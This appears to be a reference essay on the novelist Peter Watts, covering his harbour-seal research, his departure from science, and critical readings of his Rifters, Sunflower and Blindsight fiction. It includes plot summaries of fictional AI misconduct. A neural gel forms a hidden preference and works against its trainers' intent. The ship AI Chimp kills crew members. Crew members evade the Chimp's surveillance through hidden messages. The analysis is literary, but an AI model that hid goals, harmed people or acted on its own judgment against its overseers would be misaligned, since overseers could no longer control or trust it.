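# Peter Watts: marine biologist and author of Blindsight

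## His research on marine mammals and why he left it

Peter Watts (born 1958) is a Canadian novelist who trained and worked as a marine-mammal biologist. His best-known book is *Blindsight* (2006), a novel about intelligence without consciousness. He earned a master's degree in 1983 and a doctorate in 1991, and held research posts until 1995. He published his first story, "A Niche", in 1990, while he was still a doctoral student. His Rifters trilogy, about surgically altered workers who run power stations on the deep-sea floor, began with *Starfish* in 1999 and ended with *βehemoth*, published in two volumes in 2004 and 2005. He published *Echopraxia*, the companion to *Blindsight*, in 2014 and *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, about the crew of a ship that builds gates for interstellar travel, in 2018. The interviewer in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Peter Watts* (2020) told him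 that people often call him a writer of hard science fiction, meaning fiction whose author intends the invented elements to be consistent with known science.

In *Interview with Peter Watts*, from about 2004, Watts told Schellenberg and Switzer that rigorous science fiction is a thought experiment in which the writer assumes a premise, plausible or not, and works out what follows. He also thought that a scientific education, of which he had a good deal, hinders a writer, because scientists know too many reasons why an idea would fail and write for the colleague who will criticize it. His example was "Nimbus", an early story about microbes in the clouds that control the weather. He did no research for it, and in 2001 CNN reported that scientists were looking for such microbes. One lucky guess is weak evidence for his view.

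Watts earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Guelph in Ontario, in 1980 according to the title page of his doctoral thesis or 1981 according to his curriculum vitae. His master's thesis, also at Guelph, analysed where harbour porpoises gather inshore in the Bay of Fundy. He then moved to the University of British Columbia (UBC) for a doctorate under the ecologist Carl Walters. By Watts's account, Walters handed him the keys to an old van in 1985 and let him work without interference for four years.

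### Why seals come ashore

Harbour seals leave the water to rest on land, often daily and for hours at a time, a behaviour called hauling out. The number of seals on land usually peaks around midday. In *Hauling Out Behaviour of Harbour Seals (Phoca vitulina richardsi)*, Watts (1991) asked why they do this. Biologists had mostly supposed that the seals were basking or sleeping. Watts objected that seals also sleep in the water, and that a resting harbour seal can maintain its temperature without extra effort in seawater as cold as −1.8 °C. He looked instead for disadvantages to staying in the water, and mainly suspected the danger from killer whales.

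Watts estimated that a seal in British Columbia had a tiny daily risk of being killed by a killer whale, but a 50 to 85 per cent chance over five years. He assumed that 20 to 50 seal-eating killer whales were in the province's waters at any time, each taking about 1.5 seals a day from a population of 90,000. He called these calculations very crude. The upper figure is hard to believe, since it implies some 27,000 kills a year in a population that, according to the thesis, had been growing exponentially since the early 1970s. But even the lower figure would give a seal good reason to stay on the rocks when it was not feeding.

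From this he built a simple model. Prey fish rise towards the surface at night, so seals should feed then and spend the rest of the day ashore. They should return gradually through the morning, depending on how far they had gone for food, and leave nearly all at once at dusk. If each animal merely rested until it felt hungry, departures would be as gradual as arrivals. To test this, Watts counted a colony of about 200 seals on Snake Island, in the Strait of Georgia, around the clock for several days a month from 1986 to 1988. He then excluded counts from times when high tide, strong wind, rain, moulting or pupping would have distorted the pattern, which left only 95 of more than a thousand records. The model accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the remaining counts, compared with 24 to 41 per cent in random samples of the same size, and the counts showed the predicted sudden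 departure at dusk.

The basking theory was still possible, because sunshine and warmth peak in the middle of the day, when the model puts most seals ashore. Watts therefore devised an index he called flux, which measures the heat passing through a small disc of seal skin in watts per square metre. It is the sunlight and other radiation the skin absorbs, minus the heat it radiates and the heat the wind carries off. He compared flux with midday summer counts from Snake Island and two other colonies, Pam Rocks near Vancouver and Gertrude Island in Puget Sound. When flux was below zero, meaning that a seal was losing heat, it made no difference to the number of seals ashore. Above zero, the number fell steeply. At Gertrude Island, the hottest site, the summer peak came in mid-afternoon rather than at noon.

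That is the opposite of basking, and it makes sense because the blubber that keeps a seal warm in the sea traps heat on land, and harbour seals do not sweat. But nearly all the summer readings from Gertrude Island were above the threshold, nearly all those from Pam Rocks were below it, and only Snake Island had data on both sides. Some other difference between the places might therefore have produced the same curve.

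Watts settled the matter with three captive male seals, which he named Attila, Genghis and Thalidomide. He shut each one in a chamber under twelve infrared lamps for at least eight hours or until it overheated. None overheated in the dark. Under the lamps, every dry seal eventually did, even at the weakest setting of 230 watts per square metre. The animals first cooled by about half a degree and often fell asleep. Then their skin grew hotter than their core, and heat began to flow inwards. At that point a seal cannot cool itself by changing the blood flow to its skin, because sending blood there brings more heat back and withholding it traps the heat that the body makes. When Watts kept Attila wet with a garden hose, the seal's core temperature stayed within half a degree of normal under all twelve lamps.

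Attila's readings gave him an equation for how fast a seal on land heats up. In slightly simplified notation it is

*dC* = *A* + *B* + *M* × *S*

where *dC* is the change in core temperature, in degrees Celsius per minute.

- *A* is the extra heat the body makes when sensors in the skin register a very hot environment. It is zero until flux passes about 197 watts per square metre.
- *B* is the body's effort to warm itself when the core is too cold, 0.006 degrees per minute for each degree below normal.
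- *M* is the push from the environment. It equals 0.000273 × (flux + 71.5), and is zero when flux is below −71.5, the point at which the seal can just shed all its heat.
- *S* depends on how warm the core already is. It is close to zero in a cool seal, about 0.2 at normal temperature and 0.9 at one degree above, and it falls away again as the core nears two degrees above normal.

The product of *M* and *S* matters most, because it makes a seal heat faster as it gets warmer. For a seal of Attila's build on a still, sunny day, with flux steady at 100, Watts's fitted values give an *M* of 0.047. If the seal's core has just dropped by half a degree, it at first warms by less than 0.004 degrees a minute and takes about an hour and three quarters to return to normal. By then the rate has more than doubled, and it more than triples again over the next half degree. The first full degree above normal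 takes only about 40 minutes. A seal can therefore lie ashore in apparent comfort for a long time and then have to leave suddenly, as Watts had seen under the lamps.

The equation predicted the time to overheating to within half an hour in 8 of 11 runs. Watts had derived it from those same runs, all on one seal, so this checks the equation's fit more than it tests its predictions. It did worst when the seal was almost in thermal balance with its surroundings. For one such run it predicted 440 minutes, which Watts treated as a failure of the model.

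A harder test came from a computer simulation called Max, after the fictional computer personality Max Headroom. Max simulated a seal's day in six-minute steps, updating sun, air, wind and core temperature. The seal went back into the water if its core temperature rose more than a degree above normal, or if it had been ashore for six hours without food and the sun was low enough for hunting. Watts compared the results with 24 stays ashore in March and 24 in July by three wild seals carrying radio tags at Gertrude Island. Max accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in March, when it tended to overestimate how long the seal would stay ashore, and 60 per cent in July. It also predicted that on the hottest days of the year, a midday breeze of two metres per second would be enough to prevent overheating.

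To get the July result, Watts had to let the simulated seals feed by day, although the Snake Island model assumed that they fed at night. He acknowledged this in his thesis. He also conceded that the processes that limit hauling out are better understood than those that cause it, and that nobody had properly measured either the danger from predators or the success of feeding at different hours. In the introduction, he wrote that a model based on heat can find the invisible fence around a pasture but cannot predict what the animal will do inside it.

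### The research posts and the break

Most of Watts's later scientific papers came from his thesis. In 1992 he published the findings from the three colonies in *Thermal constraints on hauling out by harbour seals (Phoca vitulina)*. In 1993 he reported that fewer seals were ashore at Snake Island on spring and summer nights near the full moon, perhaps because they could see their prey better. That year he and two colleagues also published a study of how to model heat loss in marine mammals. His paper on the daily cycle of hauling out did not appear until 1996 and is the last research paper on his curriculum vitae.

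By then he had worked for two kinds of sponsor with opposite interests. From 1991 to 1993 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Guelph, funded by the International Marine Mammal Association, which depended on money from the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a campaigning charity. While there he wrote *Sealing Fate*, a 54-minute documentary that won the Environment Canada Trophy for the best film on the environment in 1993. He told Schellenberg and Switzer that he almost quit over the script. He wanted to say that people protect seal pups because big eyes and snub noses appeal to mammals, and to show a pup in an actress's arms turning into a giant banana slug. His sponsors would not let him use the phrase "Bambi syndrome". He also said that the federal government blacklisted the film as propaganda, but the only evidence he offered was second-hand stories of officials visiting tourist stands.

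In 1993 he went back to UBC as a research associate of the North Pacific Universities Marine Mammal Research Consortium, a group of four universities studying the collapse of the Steller sea lion in Alaska. He has explained his departure at least three times. In *Peter Watts* (2008), an interview with the science fiction trade magazine Locus, he alleged that his boss had presented results to the press as real data while knowing they were artefacts of the experiment, to shield the sponsors from blame. He said he left in disgust after a year and a half.

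The version from about 2004 is fuller and differs on an important point. In it, Watts said that the fishing industry, which he said supplied 95 per cent of the consortium's money, had never pressed him to change a result and had no need to, because the man he worked for was already doing the spinning. He also complained that the Vancouver Aquarium, which housed the sea lions, advertised its conservation work while saying it couldn't afford to feed them. In this version he lasted 15 months. He later told milk, an online magazine, that 90 per cent of the funding came from the industry and its banks, and that talk of disease had crowded out the question of competition with fishing boats. The figures vary a little, but Watts consistently accuses a superior of shading the science to suit the funders, without accusing the funders of asking for it.

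The consortium gave its own account in *Decline of Marine Mammals in the North Pacific* (1995), a talk on file in Alaska's legislative library with a newsletter and the 1993 annual report. It was open about its industry origins. In 1992 a seafood processors' association, on behalf of a group of industry representatives, had asked northwestern universities for research proposals. The money, about $300,000 a year, came through a foundation set up for the purpose, whose board members came from processors, trawler owners, a fisheries consultancy and a bank. The newsletter nonetheless described the work as "an independent research effort". Scientists from universities and government agencies ran the research and reported to a management committee that included university, agency and industry members.

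The record supports the substance of Watts's account of the funding. The donor list consists largely of fishing vessels, processors and trade associations, but it also includes two banks, some confidential donors and a few public bodies, such as the federal Marine Mammal Commission. It doesn't show how much each donor gave, so nobody can use it to check the figure of 90 or 95 per cent. Industry's share may have been lower by the time he left. Watts's curriculum vitae lists a $113,000 grant in 1994 from the Alaska Science and Technology Foundation, on a proposal he helped to write, and the consortium reported a grant from the same foundation for its captive sea lions. A much later disclosure to the House Natural Resources Committee in Washington listed about $4.9 million in federal money for 2006 to 2008 that reached UBC through the industry's foundation, but it does not cover 1993.

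Independence is harder to judge. Three of the management committee's thirteen members also sat on the board of the foundation that supplied the money. The newsletter expressed regret that the government had restricted fishing without sufficient data, and it asked companies for donations so that incomplete science would not "undermine the future of the North Pacific fisheries". The sponsor therefore had a strong interest in one answer. But the research plan included fishing. Its leading hypothesis was a shortage of food, with competition from people among the possible causes, and Oregon State University had begun to compile data on catches and fishing effort around the sea lions' breeding sites. The plan also included disease, but the main study of it was still waiting for funds in the 1993 report. Watts remembers that fishing was later set aside in favour of disease, but these documents do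 not show this.

The serious charge cannot be confirmed or refuted without the press coverage Watts had in mind and the experimental data behind it. He has not said in these interviews which results were artefacts, his list of publications contains no paper on sea lions, and the consortium's documents do not mention him. The charge is more specific than a general complaint about politics, and he has repeated its substance over many years, but the only evidence for it is his own account.

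Watts left his job in 1995, and unemployment insurance gave him the time to write *Starfish*. He told milk that he had wanted to be both a biologist and a writer since childhood, and that he had been collecting rejection slips since high school. He kept working in biology as a statistical consultant until 2016, at first on surveys of water birds for government bodies. In September 1996 he presented a 43-page report to the Vancouver Park Board on ways to end live whale and dolphin displays at the city's aquarium, which had lent him a seal for his doctorate and housed the consortium's sea lions. He called the report "a reasonably objective review".

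He returned to the laboratory from 2005 to 2007 on a postdoctoral fellowship in molecular genetics at the University of Toronto, where he worked on DNA barcoding, which identifies species from short stretches of their DNA. He told Locus that he took the fellowship because the business side of publishing *Blindsight* had drained his will to write. When the interview appeared in March 2008, he was finishing the fellowship and planning novels again.

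## The Rifters trilogy and the Sunflower stories

Watts's 1990 story "A Niche" puts two women in a power station on the floor of the Pacific. The capable, cheerful Jeanette Ballard breaks down, while Lenie Clarke, who is withdrawn and careless of her life, finds that she would rather stay than go home. The story became the opening of Watts's first novel, *Starfish* (1999), which *Maelstrom* (2001) and *βehemoth* continue. Watts wrote *βehemoth* as a single novel. Tor published it in two volumes, which the free edition (2004) rejoins.

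The Sunflower cycle, to which *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* belongs, began with "The Island" in 2009 and is unfinished. Its gate-building crew work under an artificial intelligence they call the Chimp. In both this series and the Rifters trilogy, an employer has designed its workers and the machine that directs them.

### Why the company wants damaged people

In the Rifters books, the Grid Authority employs rifters at the hot springs where it generates electricity, three kilometres down on the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off the west coast of North America. Its surgeons replace a rifter's left lung with a machine that splits oxygen out of seawater. Before leaving the station, the rifter lets salt water fill every pocket of gas in the body, so that no gas-filled space is left for the pressure to crush. Implants release a drug that keeps the nerves from misfiring, and white caps over the eyes let the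 rifter see in very faint light.

Surgery doesn't remove fear, and in "A Niche" Ballard works out how the Authority has dealt with it. The Authority tested both women for their tolerance of confinement, isolation and danger. Ballard concludes that the people who would score well are combat veterans, former hostages and, above all, people whose parents abused them. She thinks that stress releases opioids in the brain, and that a child who experiences this often enough becomes addicted and seeks out danger as an adult. The Authority doesn't yet know whether such people last longer than others, so it has sent down one of each and is watching them through cameras behind the mirrors. Ballard goes home and is replaced by Ken Lubin, who has scars on his wrists.

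Later recruits fit the policy. Yves Scanlon, a company psychologist, offers the sex offender Gerry Fischer a year on the sea floor in place of punishment, and another rifter, Judy Caraco, has taken a similar deal. When Scanlon visits the station, he reports that the traits helping people function there would be dysfunctional anywhere else, and that the place may be making them stronger. By then Clarke is stitching injured starfish together from spare parts, and Fischer has moved outside for good and is losing his language.

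In the notes at the back of *Starfish*, Watts cites *Psychological Trauma*, a 1987 collection edited by Bessel van der Kolk, as his source for the addiction theory. Under the same heading he lists a book by Elizabeth Loftus and Katherine Ketcham on false memories of abuse. Its relevance becomes clear in *Maelstrom*, when Clarke learns that the abuse she remembers never happened and that her employer planted the memory. The Authority had therefore caused some of the damage for which it supposedly recruited people. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Watts, Peter* describes the rifters as "mentally damaged to shape their behaviour".

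### The microbe at the vent

βehemoth is a microbe from a separate branch of life, which lost an early contest with the ancestor of everything else and survived only on the ocean floor. Its genetic material is a variant of RNA. Its membrane is leaky and its interior far less salty than the sea, which lets it absorb nitrogen compounds very efficiently. The price is that it spends a great deal of energy to avoid shrivelling in salt water. It has to keep its metabolism high, and for that it needs heat. If a current carries it away from the vent, it dies in the cold long before it reaches another.

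A human body is warm and much less salty than the sea, so a returning rifter could carry the microbe past the barrier that has confined it for billions of years. On land it would outcompete the organisms that break down dead matter and would use up the nutrients that plants need. Everything that depends on plants would starve. Patricia Rowan, the executive responsible, tells the infected Scanlon that the chance she would regret releasing him might be one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but she won't take it because all other life is at stake.

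Her precautions have come late, because equipment from the station's construction crew has already brought βehemoth ashore. The authorities have secretly burned a shipyard and part of a suburb to contain it. According to their models, they should keep killing up to two and a half billion people, after which further killing would be futile.

Much of the surrounding biology is real. Watts wrote in his notes that he had described the deep-sea creatures "pretty much as they exist", and he listed books and articles where readers could check. The main liberty he took was with their size. Most deep-sea fish are small, and his best evidence for giants is the explorer William Beebe's claim in the 1930s that he had seen a seven-foot viperfish from his diving sphere. In the novel, βehemoth lives inside the cells of the local fish and makes more ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, than it needs.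 The fish use the surplus to grow. Watts based this on Lynn Margulis's theory, which biologists now accept, that some components of our own cells were once free-living microbes. He took the idea that life began at hot vents from a 1994 paper by Michael Russell and colleagues, and it remains one hypothesis among several.

In the notes, Watts invites readers to look for errors, and the chemistry contains at least one. Scanlon says that the microbe's "pyranosal RNA" has a five-sided sugar ring, but a pyranose ring has six sides. The sugar ring in ordinary RNA has five. The rifters' faint telepathy has weaker support than anything else in the book. Watts cited a 1994 paper by Daryl Bem and Charles Honorton, which reported a statistically significant effect in volunteers cut off from sight and sound. In 1999, the year the novel appeared, Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 later studies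 and found no effect.

Watts wrote that he moved from Vancouver to Toronto after reading that the Vancouver region was overdue for a great earthquake.

### What the gels learned

The smart gels in *Starfish* are slabs of cultured nerve cells that do jobs once left to people or conventional computers. Watts got the idea from a 1992 magazine profile of Masuo Aizawa, a Tokyo researcher who had joined a few neurons into the beginnings of logic gates. Gels are trained rather than programmed. Trainers reinforce some of a gel's responses, which lowers the electrical resistance along the pathways involved, so a weaker stimulus will produce the same response next time. The trainers can tell whether the gel's answer is right, but not which part of its input led to it.

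In one chapter a physiologist named Jarvis tells a submersible pilot, Joel Kita, about a gel that ran the London underground. It had a perfect record until the day it failed to start the ventilators at a station fifteen metres below the street, and the passengers who got off a train there suffocated. The gel had learned to start the fans when a digital clock on the wall showed certain patterns, which matched the trains' arrivals because they ran to a timetable. It failed because vandals had smashed the clock. Everyone had assumed that the gel was responding to body heat, movement or carbon dioxide.

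While the clock worked, a gel that had learned the wrong cue behaved exactly like one that had learned the right one, so its perfect record was no evidence that it understood the job. Kita misses this and trusts the same kind of evidence that had reassured people in London. He has heard the story before, and he answers that it is ten years old, that engineers have since corrected the gels, and that one has flown his airship for most of a year without a mistake.

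The gel that decides the plot makes a similar mistake on a larger scale. The governments and companies fighting βehemoth don't trust one another to choose which places to destroy, so they give the choice to a gel picked at random from those that guard the computer network, and they all help train it. In its old job, the gel spent years letting simple files pass and destroying complicated programs that copied themselves. It learned a general rule from this that, above some minimum, simple systems are better than complex ones.

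The gel's new trainers give it data on two self-copying systems labelled "biosphere" and "βehemoth", names that mean nothing to it. It simulates a contest between them, and βehemoth displaces the biosphere about 71 per cent of the time. βehemoth is also much simpler, so under its old rule the gel classes βehemoth as the file and the rest of life as the infection. But its new training has also conditioned it to destroy the vent, and it cannot override that conditioning, so it plans to move a living sample of βehemoth to safety first and sends Kita to collect the rifters.

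Scanlon discovers the rule by asking the gel whether it would feel better playing chess or draughts. It immediately chooses draughts because it is simpler. He understands what this means but tells nobody, partly because his silence may save the rifters. Rowan's technicians understand it only after she brings them the recording. They override the gel and set off the nuclear charges at the vent, causing a magnitude 9.5 earthquake and a wave that kills five million refugees on the coast. A missile brings down Kita's craft, but Clarke survives and starts swimming for land. In *Maelstrom* she carries βehemoth across North America, and in the last novel she and other rifters are hiding at the bottom of the Atlantic with the executives who made them.

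The underground railway failure is the more believable of the two because it requires only a coincidence that held throughout the gel's training. To believe the other, the reader has to accept that a habit formed on computer files would carry over intact to ecosystems. Still, Watts makes the technicians' oversight plausible. They protest that Rowan's side never told them what was at stake, so they had no reason to look for a preference nobody had meant to teach.

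### A ship with a simple mind

The Sunflower stories follow the *Eriophora*, a ship that travels below the speed of light and builds gates so that later travellers can cross the galaxy quickly. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* puts the voyage at 66 million years. The crew sleep through almost all of it. The ship's AI, the Chimp, wakes a few of them when it needs them and chooses which ones.

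The gels go wrong because they keep learning, and the Chimp's designers took the opposite approach. A mind that could handle every emergency alone might also revise its goals over that much time, with no one left to correct it. So they made the Chimp less intelligent than a person but able to run the ship and follow its instructions, and they put humans aboard to solve the problems it couldn't. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "an almost idiotic AI". It is also extremely stable, and it keeps building gates even though no one on board knows any longer whether humanity still exists to use them.

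The mission's planners also shaped the crew. In "Hotshot" (2014), the story set earliest in the ship's history, they have raised a young woman, Sunday Ahzmundin, to want the voyage. They tell her she is free to refuse, but she doubts whether a choice they have shaped so thoroughly can be hers.

By the time of *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018), Sunday is the Chimp's closest friend among the crew. While searching for a missing colleague, she finds that the Chimp has been killing people it calculates are no longer worth keeping. Others are already plotting against it. Tachyon, the publisher, advertised the book by asking how to stage a mutiny while awake for only one day in a million. Over 66 million years, that comes to 66 years of waking life, enough time for a conspiracy if its members can stay in touch. They can seldom talk in person, because the Chimp decides who is awake together and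 watches them.

They get round this by leaving messages for each other on the ship. One shift hides them in music and pictures, which the Chimp stores without detecting the messages, and another shift reads them centuries later. They also meet in a forest on board where the Chimp's sensors don't work properly. The Chimp's simplicity helps them because it is poor at noticing double meanings and hardly changes, so a weakness found on one shift will still be there on the next.

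Readers of "The Island," which won a Hugo Award, already knew that a revolt had failed. That story is set late in the ship's history, with the Chimp still in command. "Giants" (2014) takes place between the two, as the ship makes a dangerous passage through a star. Reviewing *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018), the critic Russell Letson suggested that the four pieces were sections of, or companions to, a larger work in progress. Watts has kept adding to it out of order and has put five fragments online: "Hitchhiker" (2018), which the book linked to, "Strategic Retreat" (2021), "Remora" (2022), "Outtake" (2025) and "Periscope Depth" (2026). Another book, *Gremlin*, is due in 2027 and is listed as forthcoming in Tachyon Publications' *Featured New Books*.

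### Are the books bleak about people?

Most reviewers, including those who admire him, consider Watts a pessimist. The critic James Nicoll joked that he reads Watts when his will to live becomes too strong. Tachyon Publications advertises him with a line from the novelist John Scalzi, "Never cheerful. Always brilliant." The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds "quite extraordinary grimness" in *βehemoth* and credits Watts with showing a world darker than readers may wish to believe in. The Sunflower books have had a somewhat warmer reception. The Washington Post, quoted on Abbey's page for *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, said that Sunday's relationships and her faith in her companions drove the story.

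Watts replied in "En Route to Dystopia with the Angry Optimist", the essay that closes his collection *Beyond the Rift* (2013). He argued that his view of people is, if anything, too kind. His characters who do terrible things mostly do them to prevent something worse, and they suffer for it, while real people with comparable power do harm for much poorer reasons.

Rowan is his best example. She kills millions, but she believes, correctly in the novel, that the alternative is the end of all other life. She visits Scanlon because she wants someone's forgiveness. She sends her own family to safety, feels guilty about it, and stays in the city to face the earthquake. "The Island" supports him too. Sunday finds a living creature the size of a solar system in the path of the next gate and gets the Chimp to change course to spare it, then learns that the creature has used her to destroy a rival.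 Both characters mean well and the results are dreadful, so a reader can find the world of these books very dark without thinking Watts despises the people in it.

The later Rifters novels are harder to reconcile with his reply. In *Maelstrom*, Achilles Desjardins works for an agency that contains disasters, and he can seal off a district or have it burned. His employer controls him with Guilt Trip, an engineered agent that responds to the chemistry of guilt and paralyses him if he tries to do something he believes is wrong. He can still sacrifice thousands to save millions if he sincerely believes it is right. His colleague Alice Jovellanos considers this control slavery and infects him with a cure called Spartacus, trusting him to behave well without Guilt Trip.

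Desjardins has always had sadistic sexual desires, which he confined to simulations. In *βehemoth* he acts on them with real women, and he obstructs a remedy for the microbe because the emergency keeps him powerful. The torture scenes divided reviewers. In a note to the free edition, Watts (2007) contrasted the Publishers Weekly review, which called the book the capstone of a major work, with the Kirkus review, which dismissed it as "horrific porn", and allowed that they might both be right.

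Spartacus destroys Desjardins's natural capacity for guilt as well as his artificial restraint, so Desjardins shows what a sadist does with no conscience at all. His behavior reveals little about other people, and it doesn't prove that Watts thinks only force keeps people decent. Lubin, a trained killer, receives the same cure and afterwards follows his own rules, which are not gentle, without being forced to.

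Guilt Trip does more damage to Watts's defence. If an official behaves well because a drug would otherwise paralyse him, his conduct doesn't show that he is better than his real-life counterparts. The people who built that world evidently thought nobody could be trusted with such power undrugged, which is at least as dark a view of human nature as any the critics have attributed to Watts. His claim holds for Rowan, whose guilt appears to be her own, but not for the trilogy as a whole. Scanlon, who was undrugged and fully understood the danger, could have stopped the gel with a word but smiled instead.

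## Blindsight, Echopraxia and the argument about consciousness

A smart gel can run a railway without knowing what a passenger is. In *Blindsight* (2006), Watts took that idea much further, imagining aliens that travel between the stars without being aware of anything. He gave his characters reasons to suspect that evolution normally produces such creatures, and that conscious beings like us are the exception.

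### The crew and the scramblers

In 2082, tens of thousands of alien probes burn up over the Earth in a regular grid, apparently after surveying it. The ship *Theseus* goes to find whoever sent them. Far beyond the planets, it encounters *Rorschach*, a city-sized, still-growing tangle of dark spines orbiting a dim body with ten times the mass of Jupiter.

Most of the crew have had themselves altered for their work. Isaac Szpindel, the biologist, sees and hears through his instruments. Susan James, the linguist, shares her brain with three other personalities. Amanda Bates commands robots that fight faster without her. Their commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire. Vampires were a subspecies of human that preyed on ours until they died out around the dawn of history, and geneticists have since brought them back. They are far cleverer than people, but the sight of a cross gives them seizures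 unless they take a drug. Sarasti passes on the orders of the ship's artificial intelligence, which the crew call the Captain.

Siri Keeton, the narrator, had half his brain removed in childhood to treat epilepsy. Since then he has had to work out how other people feel from their behavior, and he has made a profession of it. He reads the specialists' gestures and speech and reports to Earth on what they are doing, without understanding their work.

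The crew enter *Rorschach*, where the radiation would kill them if *Theseus* couldn't repair them afterwards, and capture two scramblers, many-armed creatures that Watts compared to brittle stars. The scramblers solve problems very quickly, but Sarasti decides that they aren't conscious. *Theseus* finally blows itself up to destroy *Rorschach*, and only Keeton escapes, to take the story home.

### Seeing and speaking without awareness

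Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the visual cortex to respond to things they report not seeing. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could point to a light in the blind part of his visual field far more accurately than chance, though he insisted he was guessing. Signals from the eye reach the brain by several routes, some of which bypass the damaged area.

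In the novel, *Rorschach*'s magnetic fields blind Szpindel, and he asks Bates to throw him something. She throws a battery, and he reaches for it and nearly catches it. Watts later takes the idea further. Keeton began seeing many-jointed arms at the edge of his vision before anyone met a scrambler. Robert Cunningham, the biologist who replaces Szpindel, tells him that some unconscious part of his brain had deduced the scramblers' shape from *Rorschach*'s architecture and could only convey it as a hallucination.

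The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room thought experiment in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. Chinese writing comes in through a slot, and he follows the rules for matching symbols to other symbols. He passes out replies that a Chinese speaker would find sensible, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, however well, isn't enough for understanding.

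*Rorschach* speaks fluent English, picked up from human radio traffic. Sascha, one of James's personalities, tests it with deliberately ambiguous sentences about cousins and nephews. Someone who understood English would ask what she meant, but *Rorschach* asks a related question instead. She then insults it obscenely and decides that it has no idea what either of them is saying. Later *Rorschach* tells the crew that they are wrong to think it a Chinese Room, and threatens James by name. Szpindel points out that even this doesn't settle whether it understands, because James's name was the only one it had.

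Keeton calls himself a Chinese Room too. His girlfriend, Chelsea, takes this as proof that Searle was right, since Keeton doesn't understand the languages he works in. He answers that the whole system understands, even if no single part does, just as nobody expects one neuron to know English. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle objected that the man in the room could memorise the entire rulebook, so that there was no system outside him, and still not know a word of Chinese.

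### The argument

Sarasti makes his case with a demonstration. The crew have been torturing the scramblers with microwaves to make them solve problems. He adds oxygen, which is poisonous to them, and they keep solving at the same rate. Then he slashes Keeton's hand open. Keeton thinks of nothing but the pain, and Sarasti tells him that he is so fixed on one threat that he has missed another. With what other characters add, the reasoning runs like this:

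1. People do difficult things without awareness. Sleepwalkers hold conversations, drivers arrive with no memory of the road, and a pianist who attends to each finger plays worse.
2. Insight and learning don't require awareness either. Solutions often come after the thinker has stopped thinking about the problem, and machines already learn from experience.
3. Nor does passing for a person. An automaton that gained by imitating conscious people would get better at it, until nobody could tell the difference.
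4. Self-awareness has costs. It is slow, it uses energy, and it draws attention inwards, to pain or to pleasures such as music that do nothing for survival.
5. The survival of a trait doesn't prove that it pays. Natural selection only requires a species to beat its actual competitors, and humans may be like flightless birds on an island that no predator has reached.
6. Evolution could therefore favour intelligence without consciousness, and in most places it probably has.

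The first five steps support the first half of the sixth, that this could happen, but give almost no support to the second half, which rests on a single alien species that Watts invented.

Sascha also infers why the two sides are at war. To a scrambler, human speech is a structured signal full of references to selves and feelings but with little useful information. Decoding it wastes effort, so the scrambler classes it as a virus and its sender as an attacker. This is the most original idea in the book, but it fits badly with the rest. Watts says in his notes that a creature can track the intentions of others without being aware of itself. If so, a scrambler could use talk about feelings to predict what people will do next, as Keeton does in his job.

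### What Watts cites and what he made up

The novel ends with more than 20 pages of notes and well over a hundred references. Watts invented the scramblers and the vampires, although he supports the vampires with real papers on prion disease, hibernation and the X chromosome. He admits to making up a couple of the mental disorders. Most of the others are real, including the delusion of being dead, which Bates experiences inside *Rorschach*. The operation that removed half of Keeton's brain is also a real procedure.

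The evidence for the argument is real but uneven. Sarasti tells Keeton that by the time Keeton decides to move a finger, the signal is already halfway down his arm. That overstates what the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found in the experiments Watts cites. Libet detected brain activity about half a second before a movement, but his subjects reported deciding about a fifth of a second before it, when the signal had not yet left the brain. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that the early activity may be random fluctuation that happens to trigger a movement, rather than a decision already made. Watts also referred readers to two papers that complicate Libet's result.

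While the book was being edited, Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported in *Science* that people choosing between cars with many features chose better after a distraction than after careful thought. Watts added the finding to support his argument. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment, pooled the earlier studies and found no reliable advantage from distraction. Watts also notes that orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors more consistently than chimpanzees, which have larger brains for their size. He suggests that, "if you squint", cleverer apes may grow out of self-awareness.

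Watts was more cautious than Sarasti. He called the book a thought experiment and wrote that people who assume the benefits of consciousness must outweigh its drawbacks are "probably right", and that he hoped they were. But he added that the dodo could have reasoned the same way.

### Whether consciousness does any work

*A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), by the psychologist Bernard Baars, contains a good reply to Watts's argument. Baars proposed that the brain consists of many unconscious specialists, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. This lets them work together on a problem that none can handle alone, which would explain why a learner driver has to concentrate and an experienced one doesn't. Watts lists the book in his notes among theories of what consciousness is, but never discusses what Baars thought consciousness was for.

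Sarasti has a partial answer. He concedes that people learn their skills consciously, but calls consciousness "training wheels" and says that machines learn without it. This shows only that there is another way to learn. The philosopher Owen Flanagan had already separated two claims in *Consciousness Reconsidered* (1992): that every intelligent act could in principle be done unconsciously, and that consciousness does nothing in the creatures that have it. Even if the first is true, the second doesn't follow, just as the fact that insects fly without feathers doesn't mean that birds can.

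Evidence from blindsight patients supports Flanagan. They do much worse in the blind part of their visual field than in the rest, and they rarely use what they detect there unless an experimenter asks them to guess. A thirsty patient doesn't reach for a glass of water on that side. In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that these patients have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, blindsight is not an example of perception without awareness.

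Watts also uses "consciousness", "sentience" and "self-awareness" as if they meant the same thing. Most of the drawbacks he lists come from thinking about oneself. An animal might feel pain without thinking about itself, and so might the scramblers, which drag themselves to their panels to make the microwaves stop. Sarasti's demonstration shows that the scramblers aren't distracted the way Keeton is, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing.

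The plot gives consciousness a use. Sarasti explains that a drone could carry the data home but couldn't convince anyone, so he has to break Keeton's detachment and send back a witness who believes what he reports. Keeton learns at the end that the Captain may have been controlling Sarasti all along. If so, the speech against consciousness may have come from a machine that needed a man with feelings to deliver it.

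### What critics made of it

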